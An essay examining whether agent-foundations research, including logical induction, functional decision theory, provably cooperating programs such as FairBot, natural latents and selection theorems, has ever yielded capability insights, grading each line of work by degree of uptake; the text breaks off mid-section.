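# Whether agent-foundations research has ever yielded capability insight

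## The question, the research and the standard of proof

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of agents, meaning systems that form beliefs about a world and act in it to reach goals. Its researchers ask how an ideal agent would reason and choose, and what changes when the agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about. Most of them came to these questions from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They work mainly with definitions and proofs, while the companies behind today's strongest AI systems mainly train large neural networks and measure how they perform.

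Whether the proofs have ever helped anyone build more capable AI matters first to the theorists, who have to decide what to publish and might prefer to withhold a theorem that speeds up the technology they worry about. It also matters to legislators. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that a member of the UK House of Commons has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and that another bill is on its way in the US Congress. Such a law would raise the question of whether theoretical work on general agents could safely continue once building them was banned.

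### What the researchers set out to do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, produced an early and influential plan for the field. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) named three challenges in building an AI smarter than people: making it reliably pursue the goals its designers give it, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making it cooperate with programmers who will need to correct their own mistakes. Reliability offered the most questions that mathematicians could start on at once, and Soares and Fallenstein divided it into four branches.

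*World-models.* In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an idealized learner that predicts its next observation by considering every computable environment and favouring the simple ones. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for an agent that, unlike Solomonoff's learner, is part of its environment and computed by it. This requires deciding which environments could contain the agent, what simplicity means among those environments, and how to score the agent's performance. A related puzzle is how to connect the agent's goals to its model of the world. If the designers want diamonds and define a diamond by its atoms, the agent needs a way to find atoms in a model that may not describe the world in terms of atoms.

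*Decision theory.* A deterministic agent will take exactly one of its available actions, but to choose well it must work out what would happen if it took the others. Nobody has a satisfactory account of what "would happen" means here. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed while varying the agent's own, so it recommends defection, even though the copy is bound to make the same move as the agent.

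*Logical uncertainty.* Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. Someone who has the complete plans of a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes may still be unable to work out in time which chute it will be. The third branch looks for rules on how confident such a person should be.

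*Reasoning about successors.* An agent that designs a smarter agent cannot check all of its successor's moves in advance, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on formal proof has difficulty justifying trust in another agent that reasons the same way. Soares and Fallenstein call this branch of research Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

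Capability gains were a by-product of this plan, and its planners tried to limit them. They chose topics they thought would help with aligned systems in particular, but admitted that progress might make intelligent systems easier to design in general, for instance by giving real agents an ideal decision procedure to approximate. Their model was Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can build the whole tree, yet practical chess programs rest on the concept. *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, MIRI's overview of its research, ranks an equation that defines general intelligence above an impressive but poorly understood program, at least for safety. Soares and Fallenstein also accepted that very capable machines might arrive without this theory, since flawed methods such as causal reasoning could be good enough. A lack of capability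 gains would therefore not count against the programme on its own terms, though it would count against the claim that people need such a theory before they can build powerful agents.

Alex Altair, who works in agent foundations, defends a stronger version of the hope. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, he compares the field to the theory of computation, where a good definition of what people wanted to build turned out to apply regardless of what the machine was made of.

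The programme has since branched further, and five lines of work supply most of the candidates for a capability insight:

- Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, took up logical uncertainty with a process that prices logical sentences like shares, in such a way that no efficient trader with bounded losses can make unbounded profit.
- In decision theory, MIRI's researchers proposed that an agent treat its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output of that function would have the best result.
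- Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, drew the earlier problems together as the study of agents that are smaller than their world, consist of the same material, and can reason about and alter themselves.
- Work on natural abstractions looks for summaries of a system that many different learners would converge on, because distant parts of the system share them.
- A selection theorem states what structure an agent must have if training or competition selected it for performing well across some range of tasks.

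Few people work on agent foundations. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue of research agendas, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on natural abstractions and three on the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of agents and how they learn. A short list of successes would be weaker evidence against the ideas than if many people had worked on them.

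### The bitter lesson

The case for expecting little from theory usually starts with *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could exploit growing amounts of computation worked best by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. With a fixed amount of computation, a researcher can improve a system only by adding knowledge to it, and most researchers plan as though the amount were fixed. But over a period somewhat longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, which benefits whichever method can use it.

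Sutton rests the claim on four cases. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of the many researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. (Sutton uses chess as an example of computation winning, while Soares and Fallenstein use it as an example of theory coming first, and both have tree search in mind.) Go followed the same course about 20 years later, though the successful programs also learned how promising a position was by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a competition in the 1970s between systems with hand-written knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract and statistical systems based on hidden Markov models. The statistical systems did far more computation and won. Deep learning later used still more computation and less human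 knowledge. Early computer vision looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Modern networks have dropped all of these and keep only convolution, in which a network applies one small filter across the whole image, and a few assumptions about what can change in a picture without changing what it shows.

All four rest on a distinction between knowledge that people build into a system and methods by which the system finds things out. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning, as the ones that seem to scale without limit. He grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but argues that progress then levels off and the added knowledge complicates the system in ways that make it harder to use more computation. Sutton thinks researchers could in principle pursue both, but in practice they spend their time on one or the other and become attached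 to the approach they have invested in.

Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are so complex that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. His examples of what to leave out include space, objects, symmetries and "multiple agents". He thinks researchers should build in only the "meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". Sutton has a side in the argument, and his evidence consists of historical cases he chose himself, not an experiment. Still, the cases are large, and in each of them specialists had years to make built-in knowledge work. It is disputed whether a theorem about ideal agents counts as built-in knowledge or as a meta-method.

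### What counts as an insight

A capability insight is an idea that lets someone build a better-performing system than they otherwise could, or an equally good one at lower cost. An idea that only helps people understand a system, or foresee that it will be dangerous, may be more valuable, but it doesn't count as a capability insight.

Ideas can be taken up to different degrees, and it helps to grade them. Suppose a theorist proves how a reasoner with limited time should divide it among several unsolved problems. A company already has a scheduler, software that decides how long its AI model works on each problem. The degrees of uptake might then be as follows.

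| Grade of uptake | What has happened | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Builders borrow the vocabulary | The engineers name their existing scheduler after the theorem and leave the code alone |
| 2 | The idea shapes a design | They rewrite the scheduler around the theorem's formula and publish no comparison |
| 3 | That design beats a fair baseline | With the same model and the same computing budget, the new scheduler solves more problems than a well-tuned ordinary one |
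| 4 | A deployed frontier model uses it | The company puts the new scheduler into its flagship model and sells it to the public |

There is public evidence of a capability insight only at grade 3. Whether a result meets that grade depends largely on whether it was compared fairly with a baseline, the ordinary method that a new one has to beat under the same conditions. A new method can look good simply because its inventors spent months tuning it and an afternoon tuning the baseline. Deployment in a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, adds a different sort of evidence because it shows that a company with money at stake judged the design worth running at full scale, though the company may never publish the comparison behind that judgement.

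How far a design has travelled does not settle who deserves the credit for it. Three tests bear on that.

Anyone can check whether the builders cited the idea, but the presence or absence of a citation proves little about whether they used it. Authors cite work out of courtesy or to place themselves in a tradition, and engineers also pick up ideas in conversation without citing anyone.

*Did the idea change the design?* The answer is yes if some component would be different or missing had the builders never encountered the theory. The scheduler in the invented case fails this test because only its name changed, no matter how warmly the engineers thank the theorist.

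*Would ordinary methods have reached the same result?* Suppose a rival company had never heard of the theorem and arrived at the same schedule by trying a few hundred variants. The theorem would still be true and might explain why the schedule works, but the industry would have had the improvement without it. This is the hardest of the tests because it concerns something that did not happen. The best available evidence is usually a second team that reached the result independently. Timing also matters, since a theory that brings an improvement forward by five years has earned more credit than one that brings it forward by a month.

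### How wide to draw the field

The answer also depends on what counts as a theory of agents. If every formal theory of agents counts, including reinforcement learning and game theory, the answer is clearly yes. Levine calls reinforcement learning the dominant technique for training AI agents, and its basic picture, an agent that chooses actions to maximize a number, is a mathematical theory of agency by any definition. Anyone who wants to credit theory with modern AI can always do so by choosing this scope.

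A narrower scope includes the alignment-motivated work and universal AI, the theory that Marcus Hutter began in 2000. Its central model is AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of the program's length, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it. The two bodies of work are closely related. Soares and Fallenstein start from the work of Solomonoff and Hutter, and Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI both as a contrast, since it stands outside its environment, and as an example of the kind of understanding they would like to have of agents that are part of their environments. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a paper by Cole Wyeth and Hutter under agent foundations. But Hutter's theory is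 14 years older than the MIRI agenda and was meant to define intelligence rather than to make it safe, so any influence it has had on AI builders does not count as an achievement of the later programme.

The narrowest scope is agent foundations proper, the work that people took up for the sake of alignment. This work is the main subject because the answer is in doubt there and the decisions about publishing and prohibition apply to it. A result counts as agent foundations because of the purpose of the research, whatever branch of mathematics the proof belongs to. Soares and Fallenstein, for example, credit their programme with a result on programs that read each other's source code and cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, though a game theorist could fairly call it game theory. An advance in reinforcement learning does not count, even if an agent-foundations researcher later finds an elegant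 way to describe it.

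## What the theorems of logical induction and decision theory let an engineer build

Logical induction comes closer than anything else in agent foundations to something an engineer could build. Garrabrant and colleagues define a standard for good reasoning about logic, give an algorithm, and prove that it meets the standard, so a programmer could in principle implement it. Decision theory is further from implementation. Some of its rules can be written in a line of code, but the rule MIRI's researchers prefer depends on a concept that nobody has managed to define.

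### Sentences as shares

In *Recent Work on Agent Foundations for Robust and Beneficial AI*, Critch asks how likely it is that the tenth digit of the square root of 10 is a 7, and suggests an answer of 10% after a minute's thought, 1% after a day and 0% after unlimited time. These answers differ only because of the time spent thinking. Probability theory has rules for how confidence should change when new observations arrive, and Critch, one of the inventors of logical induction, wanted rules for how it should change as a computation proceeds.

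Logical induction is modeled on a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner posts prices every day and has to buy and sell at them, so a price of 50 cents amounts to a probability of 50%. A slow program called the deductive process publishes a few more proven sentences each day. The reasoner tries to set accurate prices before the proofs arrive.

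The traders are programs too. On day n, each one produces a strategy for responding to the prices, in time that may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Computer scientists call this polynomial time and use it as a rough definition of "efficient". A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the deductive process will publish "A or B", although neither A nor B has a proof of its own. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, which costs 5 dollars. Once "A or B" is published, at least one of the two holdings must be worth 10 dollars, so the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead.

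To measure a trader's gains, Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with what the deductive process has published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Many attractive properties follow from this one condition. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The only way to verify the claim for input n is to run the program on n. A logical inductor eventually learns the pattern and prices the claim about input n close to 1 dollar by day n, however long the program would need to run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Ramanujan's unproven formulas after checking enough of them. Software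 that did this on ordinary hardware would be a capability advance.

### The price of a digit of pi

The digits of pi provide an example of how traders force a price to be right. Suppose the market prices a series of claims that a certain digit is a 7, each about a later digit than the last. One in ten of these claims is true, no efficient program can find a pattern in them, and the market keeps pricing each one at 15 cents. A trader who sells one share of each claim receives 15 cents a share and pays out a dollar one time in ten. The trader gains 5 cents a share on average, or about 50 dollars over 1,000 shares.

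If the price stayed at 0.15 forever, the trader's profit would grow without limit. The trader must also keep its possible losses bounded, so it waits for the deductive process to settle old bets before it makes new ones, and in the proof it never has more than one share outstanding. Unbounded profit with bounded losses would be exploitation, so a logical inductor must bring the price down to 0.10. If the price had been 0.05, a buyer would have pushed it up in the same way.

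The digits of pi have to be very far out, because a computer can work out the nth digit in time polynomial in n. If the claims were about the first digit, the second and so on, a trader could calculate the answers and the prices would go to 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore pick positions with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could calculate the digit by the day its price is due.

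The logical induction criterion only rules out unlimited profit, so a market can lose 50 dollars to a trader, or 50 million, and still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a market meets the criterion. An engineer could replace the first thousand years of prices with random numbers and still have a logical inductor. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the prices in any period when a person might use the system.

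### How to construct the market

The algorithm lists all efficient traders by pairing every possible program with every possible polynomial time limit. On day n, it takes the first n traders on the list and runs each one's program for as many steps as its limit allows. It keeps the result if it is a valid trading strategy and otherwise treats the trader as doing nothing.

The next step combines the traders into a single fund. Their budgets must be capped, because one reckless trader could otherwise cancel out the profits of the others. The algorithm therefore scales down any trade that could lose more than the trader has left. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a good trader needs, so the fund includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. The copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b). With these weights, the fund can never lose more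 than 2 dollars, and if any trader on the list could exploit the market, the fund could too.

The algorithm then looks for prices at which the fund gains almost nothing: at most 1/2 of a dollar on the first day, 1/4 on the second, and half as much each day after that, for a total of less than 1 dollar. But the fund's orders depend on the prices the algorithm is choosing. An extreme case is the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy; otherwise, it is false and everyone should sell. If traders switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem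 then guarantees that a stable set of prices exists for all the sentences at once.

Knowing that the prices exist does not help much in finding them. The algorithm tries every finite list of fractional prices until it reaches one that works. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, describe this step as a brute-force enumeration of the rational numbers. Even 30 sentences priced in whole cents have about 10^60 possible lists. The budget caps also take a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to consider every combination of true and false that fits the published proofs. Thirty sentences have over a billion combinations before the proofs rule any out. A good programmer would find shortcuts for both steps, but computer scientists know of no fast method for fixed-point problems in general.

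### Where the instructions stop

Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, which they call "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the candidate prices. The order matters a great deal in practice. If the first trader whose trades use any arithmetic is number 1,000,000 on the list, it joins the market on day 1,000,000 with a weight below 1/2^1,000,000.

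No one can calculate how long a logical inductor's prices take to become accurate. Suppose a formula gave, for every provable sentence and every threshold below a dollar, such as 99 cents, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that threshold. An engineer could then test whether any given sentence has a proof. One computer would search for a proof while another ran the market past the days given by the formula and checked the prices. If the sentence has no proof, its price settles below a dollar and eventually misses one of the deadlines. The test would always finish with the right answer, but logicians have known since the 1930s that no such test exists for arithmetic. The formula therefore can't exist for any logical inductor.

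Logical induction has no useful formula for how fast it will improve, and no measurements to use instead. The missing formula alone would be less of a problem, since companies also train neural networks without one, relying on the fact that they can train a network and measure how fast it improves.

An engineer also could not direct the algorithm at a particular problem. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A logical inductor cannot devote its computing time to sentences related to the conjecture. An engineer would not learn much from its inner workings either. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the way it updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

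Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, of the University of Warwick, call logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty, but they object to the framework itself as well as the amount of computation it needs. They say it ignores the structure inside sentences, so it has no built-in connection between a claim about a particular number and the claim that some such number exists. It also assumes a formal theory such as arithmetic and gives no reason to trust that theory. They doubt that it extends easily beyond formal logic. Garrabrant and colleagues are more hopeful about this, and suggest that some of the shares could stand for the pixels of a webcam image, so that the market would learn to predict the video, but they don't develop the idea. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose instead a market in which traders pay to play a game about whether a sentence is true, though they describe this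 construction as very theoretical too.

Logical induction has hardly any built-in human knowledge, which Sutton's bitter lesson warns against, so such knowledge doesn't explain these failures. The deductive process could send the market messages such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true", with no hint of what the sentences mean, and from these alone the market would eventually develop accurate beliefs about arithmetic. Logical induction also makes use of unlimited computation, as Sutton thinks a method should. But search and learning succeeded in Sutton's cases because each increase in computing power that people could afford improved chess or speech recognition. Nobody has shown that more computing power at that scale improves the results of logical induction.

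### Three ways to play against a twin

Decision theory has a simpler test case, the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. In one version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The twin thinks much like the agent and makes the same move with probability p.

An agent using causal decision theory considers only what its actions would cause, so it assigns its twin a fixed probability q of cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 3q, and defection is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defection is worth more for any q, so the agent defects. Its twin is an exact copy and also defects, so the agent gets 1 point.

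Under evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in the 1960s, the agent treats its own action as evidence about the rest of the world. If it cooperates, the twin probably cooperates too, so with a match probability of p, cooperation is worth 3p points on average. Defection earns 1 point with probability p and 5 points with probability 1 − p, an average of 5 − 4p. The agent cooperates when 3p exceeds 5 − 4p, which happens when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 90%, cooperation is worth 2.7 points and defection 1.4, so the agent cooperates. At 60%, cooperation is worth 1.8 points and defection 2.6, so it defects.

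An engineer can program either rule in a few minutes. The evidential rule requires p, which the engineer can estimate from past games with ordinary statistics. It scores better than the other rule against a close twin, but it is decades older than MIRI's agenda and so can't be credited to it.

The programme's own contribution is functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent following the theory chooses the output of its decision function everywhere that function runs. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact twin, both players run the same function and so make the same choice. They get 3 points each if they cooperate and 1 point each if they defect, so the agent cooperates.

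Functional and evidential decision theory differ when two things are correlated but don't share a computation. In a standard example, a gene causes both a taste for cigarettes and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential reasoner may decide not to smoke, because smokers are more likely to have the gene. Functional and causal reasoners smoke if they enjoy it, because not smoking wouldn't remove the gene.

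### What would follow if a function gave another answer

To implement functional decision theory, an engineer would need a procedure for identifying which parts of the world depend on the agent's function. Identifying an exact copy of the agent is easy, but the general problem is impossible to solve because no program can always determine whether two programs compute the same thing.

An even harder problem is evaluating the options the agent does not choose. If the agent's function outputs "cooperate", that is a mathematical truth, like 7 + 5 = 12. To compare its options, the agent has to ask what would follow if the function output "defect", which is like asking what would follow if 7 + 5 were 13. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including every claim about what score defecting would earn. Researchers call this the problem of logical counterfactuals.

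People seem able to reason informally about what would follow if a true mathematical statement were false. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that in 1993, before Fermat's last theorem was proved, a mathematician could explain that if the theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of an unexpected kind. That answer still seems reasonable now that the theorem is known to be true. Causal decision theory has a formal method for working out what would follow from an action. Given a diagram of what causes what, the engineer cuts the arrows leading into the agent's action, sets the action by hand and follows the remaining arrows forward. Applying this method to mathematics would require a diagram of which mathematical facts depend on which others, and no agreed one exists.

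An obvious substitute is for the agent to search for proofs of statements like "if I do this, I get that" and take the action with the best proven outcome. Demski and Garrabrant explain how this can go wrong even in a choice between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill. Consider the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get nothing". If the agent finds a proof of this, it takes the 5. The first half of the statement is then true because the agent gets 5 dollars, and the second half is true because an "if" statement counts as true in logic when its condition is false. So the statement is true if it is provable, and a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, whenever such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. A proof therefore exists, and an agent that finds it first takes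 the 5 dollars instead of the 10.

A logical inductor is an appealing replacement for the proof search because it could price "I get nothing" on the condition that the agent takes the 10. But these bets only settle when the agent actually takes the 10. If a bad price puts the agent off the 10, it will rarely take it, so traders who bet against that price will rarely be paid. Having the agent sometimes act at random would help, but would lead to some bad decisions. Critch had not expected anyone to solve logical induction in this way for at least a decade, and the surprise made him hope that the same approach might work on decision theory and logical counterfactuals, which had seemed "out of reach".

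### Programs that read each other's code

Decision theorists have made more progress on games between programs that can read each other's code. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that receives the other's source code as input. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3 points. A player who submits a defecting program instead gets only 1, because the other program then defects too. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because a single extra space in one program's code destroys it.

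Mihaly Barasz and colleagues removed this weakness in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They define a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each one's move depends on a proof about the other's, so it seems that neither search could get started.

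Löb's theorem, which undermined the choice between the two bills, leads the two FairBots to cooperate here. If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find in it a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate, so the statement would be true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves the statement. Both searches therefore succeed and both programs cooperate, even if different programmers wrote them and their code differs in every line.

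FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. But against a program that always cooperates, it gets 3 points when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against the program that always cooperates, and still cooperates with FairBot and itself.

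The result requires each program to see the other's complete and actual code, and the original version also assumes an unlimited search for proofs. *Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) removes the second assumption by showing that the programs still cooperate when they only look for proofs up to some large but finite length. The biggest obstacle for AI developers today is that the opponent's behaviour must be provable, and nobody can prove from a large neural network's billions of parameters that it will cooperate. Whether trained networks learn to cooperate with similar networks without proofs is a question for experiment.

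### An ideal that nobody can run

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They may still be useful for capabilities, because an ideal that nobody can run can help people design something they can. The paper's example is Solomonoff's ideal learner, which is uncomputable. Garrabrant and colleagues note that its recipe of rewarding accurate predictors and penalizing complex ones is now common in machine learning under the name of ensemble methods. This resemblance would count as influence only if the inventors of those methods took the recipe from Solomonoff, and statisticians had their own reasons to average several predictions.

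A better case, which Garrabrant and colleagues mention in passing, is auto-encoding variational Bayes, a 2013 method for training networks that generate data. Exact Bayesian inference requires too much computation for such networks, so the method trains a second network to approximate it, and the formula that both networks optimize comes directly from the exact theory. Critch makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, where a mathematical model of an agent acting on partial information specifies the problem that most of the algorithms are meant to solve. He thought that programs that reason about other programs lacked such a specification, and that logical induction could provide one.

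Ideals like these are useful when engineers can make them small enough to run and still keep the part that matters. A chess program, for example, stops its search after a certain number of moves and estimates the value of the position it has reached. Logical induction can be cut down in a similar way. The step that sets the prices works for any trader or group of traders, and it keeps their total profit below 1 dollar from the first day onwards. An engineer could write 20 traders by hand, each checking for one kind of inconsistency, and find prices that keep their combined profit below that limit. A typical trader would compare the prices of a sentence and its negation. If they cost 30 and 40 cents, it would buy both for 70 cents and be certain to collect a dollar. Researchers have since applied the same kind of arbitrage to the forecasts of language models.

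But logical induction may not deserve much credit for the smaller market. The idea that a rational person's beliefs should not allow anyone a guaranteed profit goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock had already built a learning algorithm from a betting market in 2012, and describe their own work as extending that idea to every sentence of a formal language. That extension is the original part, and it makes the algorithm too computationally demanding to use. An engineer who wants only the 20 traders could have found the principle in the older literature, although a striking theorem may prompt people to look for it.

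By themselves, the theorems of logical induction earn no grade of uptake. Garrabrant and colleagues built no system with them, and proving that an algorithm works in the limit does not count as building something with it. Functional decision theory also earns no grade, because it still lacks an account of logical counterfactuals. Provable cooperation earns a generous grade 2 because FairBot is a definite design that would not exist without Löb's theorem, although its only opponents are other small programs. FairBot cooperates with far more partners than a program that requires identical code, but it uses vastly more computation, so the comparison is not fair enough for grade 3.

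## What the theorems on natural abstractions and selection say about trained systems

Research on natural abstractions and selection theorems is about what any capable agent must have inside it, however it was built, whereas logical induction and decision theory are about how an ideal agent should reason. Its results should also apply to the neural networks that companies already train, which makes them easier to compare with real systems. They can help developers only if they identify something useful that training doesn't already produce.

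### What two halves of a coin-flip record share

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learners will converge on the same summaries of the world. If the hypothesis is true, an AI that learns from the same world as people will probably have a concept of trees, for example, even if nobody teaches it the word.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical version. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the same observations, but each explains them with hidden variables of its own, called latents. Alice wants a guarantee that someone who knew Bob's latent could work out hers. She has one if her latent meets two conditions, which make it a "natural latent":

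- *Mediation.* For anyone who knows the latent, one part of the system carries no further information about another part.
- *Redundancy.* Any single part of the system is enough to work out the latent.

If a coin with an unknown bias is flipped 1,000 times and the first 500 flips include 350 heads, the second 500 will probably include about 350 too. (Wentworth and Lorell use a die.) But for someone who already knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first half doesn't help predict the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also nearly satisfies redundancy, because either half gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of about 0.02 (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 500).

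Other latents fail one of the conditions. The complete record of the first 500 flips satisfies mediation, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second half. Whether the coin favours heads is usually easy to tell from either half, but knowing that doesn't tell you how strong the bias is, so the halves still carry information about each other.

The proof works because Bob's latent must also make the halves independent, so it has to account for everything they have in common, including the bias. Bob may keep track of other things too. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Alice is guaranteed a translation only if each half alone is enough to recover her latent, because Bob could use the record of either half as his.

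If the theorem's conditions hold approximately, so does its conclusion. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes for each batch whether most flips were heads. She considers every bias equally likely beforehand. The two answers will agree unless the coin is nearly fair, so someone who sees one batch has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines Carol's answer to within about 0.12 bits.

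### From coins to neural networks

All of this assumes that the agents make identical predictions, agree on how to divide the world into parts, and have latents that fully explain how the parts are related. Even then, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from each part alone and accounts for all the dependence between the parts. Wentworth and Lorell expect approximate ones to turn up in physics. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas, which can be measured from any sizeable chunk of the gas and accounts for almost all the dependence between distant chunks.

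The claim that trained networks will tend to use natural latents is a conjecture. Wentworth and Lorell reason that a system that must pass its information through a narrow channel will tend to keep only what it needs for prediction, and a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. They offer this as an intuition and say the question wasn't their main focus. They give no method for finding natural latents in a network or for training a network to use them.

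*Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023), the main published critique, came before these theorems. It separates the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of them. Networks could converge even if his description were wrong. Jenner, Lang and Chan wrote formal proofs of several of his results, but found that some key claims had no theoretical support, and they doubted that theory was a good way to find out whether different systems converge.

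Wentworth largely accepted the complaint about missing support. He had assumed, from his intuitions about physics, that a constraint linking the parts of a system would in practice give a low-dimensional summary, and he conceded that this is arguably false in general. The 2025 paper partly answers the critique with complete proofs and error bounds, but it doesn't test the results on a trained network.

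### How an observer can learn a doctor's causal model

Selection theorems infer an agent's structure from its performance. An influential forerunner is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Wentworth pointed out in 2021 that a controller that always does the same thing can satisfy this theorem, so it falls well short of proving that any good controller must have a model of the system it controls, which is what people often cite it for.

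Richens and Everitt (2024), both at Google DeepMind, cite this criticism in *Robust agents learn causal world models* and prove a more precise result. They consider an agent that makes a decision based on observations, where the decision doesn't affect the environment. Their example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and then moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. The doctor knows what has changed but has no chance to retrain.

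Suppose the agent makes near-optimal decisions after every change of this kind to any variable in the environment and every random mixture of such changes. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments, an observer who knows the agent's utility function can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model includes every variable that affects the agent's utility, even those the agent never observes directly. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the model's errors are roughly proportional to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing.

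The observer mixes two changes and finds the point where the agent's decision flips. Suppose the observer has fixed every relevant variable in ward A and can calculate that an operation there gains 3 points of utility. In ward B, the operation loses an unknown number of points, x. The observer tells the doctor that a patient comes from ward A with probability p and otherwise from ward B. The doctor should operate whenever 3p is greater than x(1 − p). If the doctor starts operating when p reaches 0.25, x must be 1. Repeating this with other mixtures gives the observer enough equations to reconstruct the whole model.

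Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They measured how errors in the recovered model depended on the agent's shortfall, with random guessing for comparison. They also proved that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find near-optimal decisions. Learning to adapt to these changes is therefore equivalent to learning the causal model.

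### How an observer can learn the odds of a sticking door

The theorem about doctors doesn't cover agents whose actions change the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does, but it makes other simplifying assumptions. The world has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. The agent accepts goals made up of sub-goals to achieve in order, possibly with alternatives ("do this sequence or that one"). It always takes the same action in the same situation. For any goal with at most n sub-goals in a row, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

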